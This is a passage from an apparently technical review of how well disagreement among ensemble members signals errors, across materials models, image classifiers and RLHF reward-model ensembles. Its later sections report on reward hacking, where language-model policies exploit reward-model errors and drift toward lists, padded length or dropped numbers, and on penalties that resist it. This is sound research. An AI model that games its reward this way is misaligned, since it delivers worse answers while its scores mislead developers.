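The score was also usually within a factor of ten of the true error, over a range of about five orders of magnitude. That is a loose standard, and such a wide range makes a high rank correlation easier to reach. Liu and colleagues also used the same test set to choose the weights and number of models as they did to get the 0.87. Later tests on other data are more convincing. The correlation was highest for metals and alloys, at 0.92, followed by inorganic compounds at 0.88 and a mixed group of other materials at 0.82, but for carbon, disagreement and error were only loosely linked.

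A single model with a built-in confidence estimate also reached 0.87 on the main test set, although its errors at a given confidence varied by up to a factor of 100. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier five-member ordinary ensemble that systematically underestimated its errors, but they did not train an ordinary ensemble themselves for comparison.

### When every member extrapolates the same way

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) also tested carbon, in more detail, in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They trained 100 networks on random resamples of the data and 100 on the full data with different starting weights, and built two further ensembles from a single network. On familiar structures, disagreement between the resampled networks correlated most strongly with error, but it was often too small, especially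 for forces. The researchers suggest that the resamples differed little because many training examples were near-copies from the same simulations.

They then compressed and stretched crystals by up to 10%. For graphene and graphite, errors grew at the extremes, and the spread often did not grow enough to match. For diamond, most of the true energies lay outside the ensembles' one-standard-deviation bands. The predicted energy levelled off as the crystal stretched, when it should have risen, and the spread stayed small. All four types of ensemble had this problem. The stretched and compressed diamond structures barely overlapped with the training data, so resampling that data could not supply the missing examples.

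Members can also share errors that come from DFT itself. Because DFT is an approximation, potentials trained on the same version of it inherit the same errors, and a test against that version cannot expose them. *Errors that matter* (2026) trains members on several versions of DFT and calibrates the ensemble against laboratory measurements. Disagreement between these members can reflect uncertainty in the reference data, which new seeds or architectures would not reveal. An error common to all the versions would still not show up as disagreement, though the laboratory measurements could expose it.

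### Which failures could each study detect?

Most of these studies used tests that could detect only some of the three failures.

| Study | Level failure | Ranking failure | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirscher and colleagues | Not tested for disagreement | No reliable difference from seeds | Not measured separately |
| Buddenkotte and colleagues | Not tested for disagreement | Not tested | Found, but less than with seeds |
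| Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues | Hidden by separate cut-offs for each dataset | Partial: many false alarms and some missed failures | Possible among the missed failures |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* | Found, but smaller than with seeds | Not tested | Possible cause of low coverage |
| Musielewicz and colleagues | Found on unfamiliar cases | Unclear | Not measured separately |
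| Liu and colleagues | Not apparent within a factor of ten | Weak link to error for carbon | Errors in DFT undetectable |
| Kurniawan and colleagues | Found for resampled data | Found on distorted crystals | Found for diamond |

In every level failure in this table, the spread was too small. None of these studies found the opposite problem from the error model, where a diverse ensemble's average is much more accurate than its spread implies. They may have had little chance to find it, because their ensemble members shared training data, reference calculations or both. None of the studies trained several designs with several seeds each, which the test proposed earlier would require.

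## What happens when members are trained to disagree or to use different features?

Varying architectures or training data does not directly control how much the members disagree. Other methods train members to disagree by rewarding them for giving different answers or for relying on different features of the input. The disagreement score then partly measures how well that training worked. Whether the score is still useful depends largely on which inputs the training made the members disagree about.

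### A reward for disagreement

The most direct method adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. All members train together on

loss = (average loss of the members) − r × (their disagreement)

A larger r produces more disagreement but a worse fit to the labels, and a negative r discourages disagreement. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tests four versions of this idea, one of which rewards Jensen-Shannon disagreement itself. Anyone who trains an ensemble with this reward and reports its Jensen-Shannon disagreement as epistemic uncertainty is reporting a number that the training deliberately increased.

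Negative correlation learning, which dates from the 1990s, looks less circular. It rewards each member for deviating from the average in the opposite direction to the others. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, use a version of this reward for classifiers:

−Σ_i (p_i − p̄) · Σ_{j≠i} (p_j − p̄)

Here p_i is member i's list of class probabilities. The deviations from the average p̄ sum to zero, so the inner sum equals −(p_i − p̄). The whole expression is therefore Σ_i ‖p_i − p̄‖². This is the number of members times the variance summed over the classes, so rewarding negative correlation is the same as rewarding variance.

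The score may still be useful despite this circularity. Training on the labels still makes the members agree where the answer is clear, so the reward for disagreement might mainly affect inputs where the data allow more than one answer. If errors are also more common on those inputs, the ranking could even improve. The size of the disagreement is harder to defend, because it depends on r, which the designer chooses without knowing how much the models have left to learn.

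### Learner collusion

One natural choice is to measure disagreement as the members' average loss minus the loss of the ensemble's average prediction, and to set r to 1. The members' average loss then cancels out, and training minimises the ensemble's own loss. This is called joint training. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that it does worse than training each member separately, even though the ensemble's loss is what users care about.

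Suppose the true value for some input is 10 and two identical members both predict 12. Their average has a squared error of 4, and the variance is zero. Now add 5 to the first member's prediction and subtract 5 from the second's, giving 17 and 7. The average and its squared error are unchanged, but the variance is now 25. The members have learned nothing new, and their individual squared errors now average 29, up from 4.

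For a shift of size s, the training loss in this example is 4 + (1 − r)s². When r is below 1, shifting the predictions apart raises the loss. When r is 1, the shift doesn't change the loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't bring the members back together. When r is above 1, the loss falls without limit as the shift grows. Jeffares and colleagues prove this last result for a wide class of losses and call such cancelling shifts "learner collusion".

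A shift that is the same for every input can change the ranking as well as cause a level failure. Suppose that before the shift the first member predicts d above the average and the second predicts d below it. The variance is then d², and a shift of 5 changes it to (d + 5)².

| Input | Original difference d | Variance before the shift | Variance after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 36 |
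| B | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 16 |

The members originally disagreed about input C and agreed about input B, but after the shift C has the lower score.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for collusion by raising r gradually from 0 to 1 on several regression datasets. Disagreement stayed low over most of the range and rose sharply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. On weather data, disagreement went from about 0.02 to as much as 2.5, while the ensemble's squared error stayed between about 0.11 and 0.13.

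They then removed each member's average offset relative to the ensemble, which leaves the average prediction unchanged. At r = 1 this typically removed about half the disagreement. The rest may include shifts that vary from input to input, which this correction cannot remove. Dropping members at random also raised the error sharply near r = 1, as expected if the remaining offsets no longer cancelled.

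Joint training lowered accuracy substantially. On ImageNet, five jointly trained ResNet-18s classified 62.7% of test images correctly, compared with 68.1% for five trained separately. Most of the drop appeared only as r approached 1, so a small reward may be safe. The reversal in the table is a risk inferred from the arithmetic. The experiments did not test for it, because they did not measure how well disagreement ranks errors.

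### Where the extra disagreement falls

In 2023, Abe and colleagues tested a wider range of rewards. They trained 574 classification ensembles of three or four networks, rewarding disagreement in some and penalizing it in others. The effect on accuracy depended on network size.

| Training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rewarded | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 got worse and 29% did not change significantly |
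| Disagreement penalised | 56% of 82 got worse | 74% of 149 were about the same or better |

Calibration followed a similar pattern. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered the accuracy of three ResNet-18s from 71.5% to 70.2%.

Their explanation is that large networks make mostly confident, correct predictions. If every member gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the members can't disagree much more unless at least one of them lowers that probability. Small networks are uncertain or wrong more often, and differences between members can help correct their predictions. Consistent with this explanation, large ensembles that predict quantities instead of classes could benefit from a reward for disagreement, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

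Abe and colleagues took the test images that caused the most disagreement in ensembles rewarded for disagreeing, and checked how a standard ensemble classified them. With both small and large networks, the standard ensemble classified most of these images correctly, and the share it got right rose with the strength of the reward. The reward had therefore mostly created disagreement on images where there was no need to warn of a likely error.

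Such a pattern could easily make disagreement worse at ranking errors, but the study measured the ensembles' performance, not the reliability of the disagreement score. Even if an ensemble classifies most high-disagreement images correctly, its error rate on them can still be higher than on the other images.

A second experiment used no reward. The researchers formed more than 1,000 ensembles of four, with matching or different architectures, from a pool of 304 separately trained networks. When the members were equally good, mixed architectures performed slightly better. But the best ensembles combined the strongest networks, whose predictions were nearly identical. Designing an ensemble for the highest accuracy may therefore leave very little disagreement to use as a warning.

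### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

A reward that applies to the training data competes with the labels. Two methods, DivDis and D-BAT, avoid this by applying it to other inputs:

1. Every member learns to classify the labelled training examples.
2. The designer supplies a second set of unlabelled inputs that differ from the training data.
3. On this second set, training penalises pairs of members for agreeing.

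Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, give the D-BAT penalty, under the name A2D, for two members p and q:

−ln[ p(ŷ)(1 − q(ŷ)) + q(ŷ)(1 − p(ŷ)) ]

Here ŷ is the label with the highest probability under p. The expression in square brackets is the chance that exactly one member would pick ŷ if each picked a label at random according to its probabilities. When both give ŷ a probability of 0.9, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. When one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. The penalty reaches zero only when one member gives ŷ a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.

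The resulting disagreement arguably reflects epistemic uncertainty. Members that differ only in their random seed may all find the same solution, even if the labels would allow a very different one. D-BAT searches for that different solution. If it finds two models that fit the labels equally well but disagree on a new input, the labels do not determine the answer for that input.

On this reading, though, disagreement measures how far apart two acceptable models can be, whereas posterior variance measures how far apart plausible models typically are. The penalty also rewards members for confidently contradicting each other on every unlabelled input, including those with an obvious answer. And if disagreement is later tested as a warning signal on inputs like those in the second set, the test partly repeats the training task. Rubinstein and colleagues found some evidence that the disagreement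 carries over to other inputs. Their D-BAT ensemble separated nature photographs from ImageNet equally well, with an AUROC of 0.971, whether it was trained to disagree on photographs chosen to fool classifiers or on drawings and other renditions of familiar objects.

Mehrtens and colleagues used random noise instead of real images for the second set and rewarded members for giving outputs at right angles to one another. For two members, the reward is ln(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between their raw outputs. Its maximum is zero, reached when the outputs are perpendicular.

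With five networks trained on CIFAR-10, the noise-based reward raised accuracy on the most heavily corrupted images from 54.3% to 57.9% and lowered expected calibration error from 0.170 to 0.134. Negative correlation on the training data barely changed either. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, the noise-based reward raised AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ImageNet photographs from 0.80 to 0.92, while negative correlation lowered it to 0.73.

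These results favour rewarding disagreement away from the training data. But the detection score was the confidence of the average prediction, so the experiment shows that diversity improved the average but does not test disagreement itself. The researchers also measured the calibration errors after rescaling the confidences separately for each dataset and corruption level, which a user could not do without knowing how corrupted each image is.

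### An ensemble that disagrees about everything

Suitable unlabelled data are hard to find for a dataset as varied as ImageNet. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore propose Scalable Ensemble Diversification, which applies the D-BAT penalty to difficult training images. Each image gets a weight equal to the ensemble's loss on it divided by the square of the average loss in the current batch. Losses are high early in training, so the weights start small and grow once the ensemble is good enough to identify difficult images. To save computation, each step compares only one random pair of members.

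The five members share a frozen, pre-trained network and differ only in the last two layers. Any error from the frozen layers is likely to affect all five.

The paper measures disagreement in two ways. The first counts the different labels that the members choose. The second is the Predictive Diversity Score (PDS), which adds up, over all classes, the highest probability that any member gives to the class:

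PDS = Σ_k max_m p_m(k)

The paper's formula also divides by the number of classes, but its main results appear to omit this division. Without it, PDS is 1 when the members are identical and 5 when five members are certain of five different classes. For the lesion models, it is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. With two members and two classes, it equals 1 + |p − q|, so it ranks inputs in the same order as variance. Like variance, it therefore responds to differences in confidence as well as in labels.

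The researchers selected one ensemble to detect corrupted images and another to detect images of new classes. The table also includes an ordinary ensemble with the same frozen layers.

| Ensemble | Images | Different labels | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption detector | Familiar | 5.00 | 3.98 |
| Corruption detector | Mildly corrupted | 5.00 | 4.16 |
| Corruption detector | Severely corrupted | 5.00 | 4.46 |
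| New-class detector | Familiar | 1.36 | 1.54 |
| New-class detector | iNaturalist | 4.68 | 4.06 |
| New-class detector | OpenImages-O | 4.11 | 3.53 |
| Ordinary | Familiar | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary | Severely corrupted | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Ordinary | iNaturalist | 1.31 | 1.10 |

In the corruption detector, the five members chose five different labels for both familiar and corrupted images, so the number of distinct labels could not separate the two. PDS still could, because the members' probabilities overlapped slightly more on familiar images. But a high PDS no longer meant that an image was unfamiliar, since familiar images scored far higher here than unfamiliar images did in the ordinary ensemble.

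If five members always give five different labels, at most one of them can be right. The ensemble's accuracy on familiar images was 1.0%, compared with about 85% for a single network, so the ensemble could serve only as an alarm alongside a separate classifier. The new-class detector was much more usable because its members mostly agreed on familiar images and kept an accuracy of 82.9%.

A supplementary comparison shows how much detection depended on the choice of score. It gives the AUROC for separating each type of image from familiar images. All rows except the last use an ensemble trained with the new method.

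| Score | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDS | 0.686 | 0.896 | 0.977 | 0.941 |
| Average energy | 0.633 | 0.858 | 0.977 | 0.908 |
| D-BAT penalty used as a score | 0.685 | 0.896 | 0.962 | 0.917 |
| Confidence of the average prediction | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.580 | 0.826 | 0.960 | 0.916 |
| Average member entropy | 0.580 | 0.825 | 0.960 | 0.916 |
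| Jensen-Shannon disagreement | 0.503 | 0.539 | 0.586 | 0.576 |
| Confidence of a single network | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |

PDS was the best score or tied for best on every type of image, while Jensen-Shannon disagreement was barely better than chance. Saturation might explain the poor Jensen-Shannon result on corrupted images, because five members that are confident and conflict with each other push Jensen-Shannon disagreement towards its maximum on familiar images too.

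The result for iNaturalist is harder to explain. PDS divided by five is the chance of correctly guessing which member produced a randomly drawn label, and Jensen-Shannon disagreement measures the same dependence between member and label, in nats. Standard inequalities imply that the new-class detector's Jensen-Shannon disagreement averaged at least 0.86 nats on iNaturalist and at most 0.43 on familiar images. A score whose averages differ this much would normally separate the two sets well. The supplementary comparison may have used a different ensemble or a different calculation, so it is weak evidence against Jensen-Shannon disagreement.

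For new classes, PDS beat the confidence of a single network by only 0.02 to 0.03. With a ResNet-18 as the frozen network, the new method beat an ordinary ensemble by only about 0.01 on these images. Larger ensembles did not help, and with 50 members, AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.934, lower than for a single network. PDS did very poorly in the ordinary ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.592 on iNaturalist. But the members of that ensemble differ only in their last two layers and have little chance to disagree, so this result doesn't show how PDS would do with five fully separate networks.

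The images with the highest PDS also raise doubts about what the score measures. One is a comic-style picture of a cowboy hat that some members labelled "comic book". Both labels are defensible, so at least some of the disagreement reflects ambiguity, which is usually classed as aleatoric uncertainty. This is to be expected, since the method makes members disagree about difficult training images, and some of those are difficult because they have more than one reasonable label.

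The method did improve the average prediction. On renditions of familiar objects, five members reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for the ordinary ensemble, with almost no loss on ordinary photographs. This seems to conflict with the finding that rewards harm large networks, possibly because the new method concentrates its penalty on images that are difficult for the ensemble instead of spreading it over confident, correct predictions.

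### Disagreement through large weights

A designer can also increase disagreement without comparing members. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) proposes DARE, which trains each member separately and rewards it for having large weights. The reward is the average of ln(w²) over the network's weights, and it applies only while the training loss is below a threshold τ. When the loss rises above τ, training goes back to fitting the data.

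The idea is that some weights hardly matter for the training data, because the features they multiply are almost always close to zero. Those weights can grow without spoiling the fit. An unfamiliar input that activates such a feature then produces large outputs that differ from member to member. For a linear model, and under simplifying assumptions, de Mathelin and colleagues derive the variance of weight k across members:

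max(cτ / s_k² − w_k², 0)

Here s_k² is the average squared value of feature k in the training data, w_k is the feature's true weight and c is a constant. Suppose two features are irrelevant to the answer, so their true weights are zero, and their average squared values are 1 and 0.01. A value of 1 on the second feature then contributes 100 times as much variance as a value of 1 on the first. This is sensible for flagging unusual inputs, because a value of 1 is ordinary for the first feature and extreme for the second.

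The formula also shows that τ controls the size of the variance, as the scale of the starting weights did in Young's linear model. DARE sets τ at 1.25 times the validation loss of an ordinary ensemble, which limits the damage to accuracy but does not tie the variance to the actual error on unfamiliar inputs.

In tests on counting vehicles in traffic-camera images, DARE was still often better calibrated than an ordinary ensemble. The main measure was negative log-likelihood (lower is better), which penalises wrong predictions and variances that are too large or too small.

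| Test images | Ordinary ensemble | Negative correlation | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| From new cameras | 6.04 | 5.97 | 3.64 |
| Partly blocked by a bus | 3.66 | 4.02 | 2.99 |
| Blurred by water drops | 2.25 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

The score improved much more on new cameras than it worsened on familiar ones, where it rose from 1.03 to 1.18. Negative correlation made little difference or did harm. These figures use each ensemble's total variance, so they do not isolate disagreement.

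DARE at first failed in classification. Softmax, the final step that converts raw outputs to probabilities, turns large outputs into high confidence, even on unfamiliar inputs, where confidence should be low. de Mathelin and colleagues removed softmax and trained with squared error instead. AUROC for separating pictures of clothing from handwritten digits rose from 0.63 with a conventional ensemble to 0.97 with DARE. But a conventional ensemble with the same change to its loss reached 0.93, so the large weights added little. For separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, DARE did worse than the conventional ensemble, at 0.83 against 0.86. The score in these tests measured how far the raw outputs were from a confident prediction, not how much the members disagreed.

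### When two cues conflict

Rewards for disagreement often work by making members rely on different features. Suppose an ensemble has to tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One member learns to recognise the animal's shape and another the background. Both fit the training data perfectly. The table gives each member's probability of "cow" for three new photographs.

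| Photograph | Shape member | Background member | Jensen-Shannon disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.495 |
| Blurred camel on grass | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.005 |

Disagreement is high when the two cues conflict. It is almost zero for the blurred camel, which both members misclassify, because the cues agree. Conflict is a good warning if photographs with conflicting cues are rare and usually difficult. If the system moves to a region where cows and camels stand on grass and sand equally often, it will flag half of all photographs as uncertain, although the shape member may classify nearly all of them correctly.

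Rubinstein and colleagues ran such an experiment on photographs of water birds and land birds, most of them in front of a matching background. They measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. An average of four conventionally trained networks scored 72.0%, an average of four DivDis members scored 78.3%, and the best single DivDis member scored 87.2%. That member had presumably learned to rely more on the bird, and averaging it with members that relied on the background lost much of the benefit.

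Cues can also conflict without anyone intending it. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, studied shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in training but not elsewhere. They sorted images of the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and trained ordinary ensembles of three networks. In some versions of the data, they coloured either the whole image or a single pixel according to the image's class. They tested every ensemble on the digit 0, which was not in the training data.

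Without a shortcut, disagreement varied widely between images and was rarely complete. When colour marked the class in 95% or 100% of the training images, disagreement was close to its maximum for most of the zeros, and each member was almost certain of its own prediction. The single coloured pixel had a similar but weaker effect. When it appeared in every training image, the members began to agree again later in training.

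The zeros were unfamiliar to all the ensembles, so an alarm based on disagreement would have worked well after training with the colour shortcut and poorly without it. Disagreement depended on the cues in the training data as well as on how unfamiliar the input was. Wimmer and colleagues think this can reconcile the views of epistemic uncertainty as ignorance and as conflict, with each appearing in different learning situations. They also warn that conflict may have causes other than shortcuts, and that members may not disagree at all if they all learn the same shortcut. Their ensembles were small and not deliberately diverse, but deliberately making members use different cues is likely to create the same kind of conflict.

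### Different features without a reward for different answers

*DICE* (Rame and Cord, 2021) separates using different features from disagreeing. It encourages members "to predict the same thing, but for different reasons". An extra network receives pairs of internal features, one from each of two members, and learns to tell whether they came from the same image or from two images of the same class. The members learn to make this network fail. If both have picked up a background detail, it will match only when the features come from the same image, so at least one member has to drop it. Information about the class matches in both cases, so the members can keep it.

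Rame and Cord's main result is that five networks trained with DICE were as accurate on CIFAR-100 as seven trained separately. They also report better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar images. Because DICE does not reward different predictions, disagreement among its members is less a direct result of the training objective than it is with D-BAT or negative correlation. DICE also directly targets shared errors, since a misleading detail is less likely to mislead every member if only one uses it.

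Diversity can make an ensemble under-confident even when it improves accuracy. The ensemble's confidence is the highest probability in its average prediction, which cannot exceed the average of the members' confidences. If the members are well calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than its members are on average, the ensemble must be under-confident.

In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles of 16 members that share a large pre-trained network and differ in small sets of added weights. They report that these members are more diverse than those of an ordinary ensemble, although nothing in the training rewards disagreement. On CIFAR-100, a single member was 79.6% accurate, with an expected calibration error of 0.014. The ensemble was 82.5% accurate, but its calibration error rose to 0.035 because its confidence did not rise as much as its accuracy.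 That error was still much lower than the ordinary ensemble's 0.100. On photographs of skin lesions, where single members were less well calibrated and the ensemble remained slightly over-confident, combining 16 members reduced the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.037.

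## Does disagreement hold up when something is optimised against the ensemble?

Optimisation selects inputs because the ensemble scores them highly, whereas most of the experiments so far did not choose their test inputs this way. A program that searches for high-scoring answers finds both good ones and overrated ones, and the longer it searches, the more overrated the top-scoring answer is likely to be. A penalty on disagreement can reject an answer that only some members overrate, but not one that they all overrate by the same amount.

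Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how large the problem can get. Suppose a program generates K answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest average score from M members. Each member's error on an answer has a shared part with variance C and a private part with variance U. As in the earlier error model, averaging shrinks only the private part, which leaves an error variance of

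v = C + U/M

If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average.

With five members, U = 1 and no shared error (C = 0), the overstatement is at most 1.05 for 16 answers and 1.92 for 10,000. If C is 1, these limits rise to 2.58 and 4.70, but the expected disagreement stays the same. C includes only errors that vary from answer to answer, because adding the same error to every answer does not change which one scores highest.

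### Penalties and worst-member rules

Language models provide the best-studied case. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ original model)

The KL term keeps the policy close to the model it started from. If its weight β is too small, the policy can raise its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors while its responses get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

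With an ensemble of reward models, the developer has to combine several scores r_m into one reward. There are three common rules:

- The mean r̄ ignores disagreement.
- The variance penalty is r̄ − λV, where V is the members' variance for that response and λ is a weight that the developer chooses.
- The worst-member rule takes the lowest score, min r_m.

For the earlier predicted rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives 0.54, and the worst-member rule gives 0.1.

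The last two rules work only if the members' scores are comparable. Preference data determine the difference between two responses' scores but not their level. Suppose one member scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11. The members agree on the difference, yet the variance between them is 25 for each response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fix this in *Helping or Herding?* with a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

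*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar term so that variance will reflect "genuine uncertainty" and not arbitrary offsets. Removing the offsets is necessary, but it does not show that the remaining variance is epistemic. Part of that variance comes from a second term in the same loss, which is designed to keep the members from converging.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules on ordinary ensembles of five reward models. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges, labelling the training pairs and scoring the final responses. In half the conditions, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

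The first tests used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n as high as 12,500, neither the variance penalty nor the worst-member rule led to overoptimisation, but averaging the members' rewards did when labels were noisy. The final responses chosen using ensembles were up to about 30% better than those chosen using single reward models when labels were clean, and up to about 75% better when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered response quality.

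Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the members during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty. The policy had evidently been drifting towards responses the members disagreed about, and the penalty mostly stopped this. This is good evidence that disagreement can help, but the setup was favourable because the judge that defined quality also produced the labels. The labels therefore contained random flips but no systematic errors for the members to share.

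### Members from different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and made the members more different. They pretrained a language model five times, each time with a different seed and a different sample of text, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. In some of their ensembles the members shared one pretraining run, and in others each member came from a separate run.

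All the reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they often made different choices when used to select summaries. Given 64 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not.

The table shows two of the tests. A still larger reward model scored the results, as a win rate against the untrained policy in the first test and as an average reward in the second.

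| Test | Members differ in | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 summaries, largest models | Fine-tuning seed | 85.3% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Best of 64 summaries, largest models | Pretraining seed | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Dialogue after reinforcement learning, smallest models | Fine-tuning seed | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Dialogue after reinforcement learning, smallest models | Pretraining seed | −0.35 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

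Averaging helped more when the members came from different pretraining runs, which suggests that they shared fewer errors. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the members and might share some of their errors, but a separate language model also preferred the more diverse ensemble's summaries.

In the dialogue test, which used the weakest KL penalty tried at that size, subtracting the standard deviation helped the less diverse ensemble and hurt the more diverse one. Subtracting too much would have this effect. But the evidence is thin. On summaries at the weakest KL penalty, the smallest models showed the same pattern, while the largest showed the reverse. Overall, Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

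Some errors persisted in every ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers that people had rated. Training on summary preferences doubled the length of the summaries and of the longest passage copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes. Policies trained against individual members drifted the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved to responses so unlike the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

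### Members that differ in more than their seeds

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if reward models err independently, the true quality of a policy trained on their average approaches the best achievable value, with a gap that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of members. If the members come from the same base model and share its errors, the average instead approaches the shared bias.

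Using different base models does not guarantee that judges' errors are independent. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a panel of four judges, drawn from a pool of five models in three families, was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. For M judges with equal error variances and an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ), so 1.5 implies a correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that noise in such a reference is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole panel.

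*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems. The reward was the average verdict of four evaluators from different model families, one of which was the model being trained. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment used only the mean verdict, so it does not show whether disagreement would have given a warning.

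Members can also differ in their data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a worst-member rule to models tied to different subsets of the preference data. Before taking the minimum, it corrects each member's reward for arbitrary offsets, using responses outside that member's subset.

When members differ in whose preferences they represent, penalising disagreement may be a mistake. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits small ensembles so that the share of members preferring a response matches the share of annotators who did. Ensembles of two to four members matched the votes better than any single model could by always picking the majority's choice. If such an ensemble splits evenly, it may be correctly predicting a split vote. Subtracting its variance from the reward would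 steer the policy away from controversial responses, even if the ensemble predicted people's preferences accurately.

### Does a diverse ensemble need a different penalty?

The effect of diversity on the penalty depends on how it changes the spread of the members' rewards. If it doubles the standard deviation for every response, the variance quadruples, and the developer has to cut λ to a quarter of its value to keep the same penalty. If it adds the same variance to every response, a variance penalty lowers all the rewards equally, so the policy's choices stay the same.

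A standard-deviation penalty behaves differently, because adding the same amount to two variances shrinks the gap between their square roots. In the earlier house-price example, diversity raised the variances from 1 and 3 to 5 and 7. The penalties would rise from 1 and 1.73 to 2.24 and 2.65, but the gap between them would shrink from 0.73 to 0.41, so the rule would separate the two less. If diversity causes a ranking failure, no choice of λ will repair it. The worst-member rule has no weight to adjust.

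Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, try to remove the need for tuning. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the more pessimistic members, at a cost of β per nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting reward is

−β ln[(1/M) Σ_m exp(−r_m/β)]

This approaches the mean when β is large and the worst member when β is small. For normally distributed scores it equals r̄ − V/(2β), so λ should be 1/(2β). They set β equal to the weight on the policy's KL term, but acknowledge that the two could differ.

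For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the full formula and the variance penalty nearly agree at β = 1, giving 0.533 and 0.537. At β = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.21, but the variance penalty gives −0.03, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues warn that this can happen when scores fall into two groups. Members that rely on different cues seem especially likely to produce such scores.

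They also suggest that tuning λ freely may have compensated for a badly calibrated variance. Setting λ from theory removes that correction, which matters most when designers have changed the ensemble's spread on purpose. The paper reports no experiments with trained reward models.

There is little direct evidence on retuning λ for diverse ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked, but their ensemble members differed only by seed. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reused their variance penalty with five reward models and made a new choice of λ from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Neither study compared the best λ for an ordinary ensemble with the best for a diverse one.

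Afrin and Shihab did choose the penalty weight for their own panel, using separate questions. Five judges then picked the best of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The chosen answer was correct 10.8% of the time with the variance penalty or the worst-member rule, 10.0% with the mean and 7.5% with the best single judge. This was a weak test, because the differences are within the noise and the model writing the answers was right only 3% of the time. Still, compared with using one judge, averaging alone clearly reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality. Most of the benefit of diversity may therefore be available without a penalty.

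Another option is to use disagreement only as an alarm. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared disagreement between two reward models with response quality. On ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so penalising disagreement would mostly have added noise. On responses far from the ordinary ones it was −0.70, though the researchers had selected those responses partly for high disagreement, which may have strengthened the link. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, uses several ready-made reward models only to estimate uncertainty and optimises a single reward, so the scale of the disagreement does not enter that reward directly.

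### Value functions learned from recorded data

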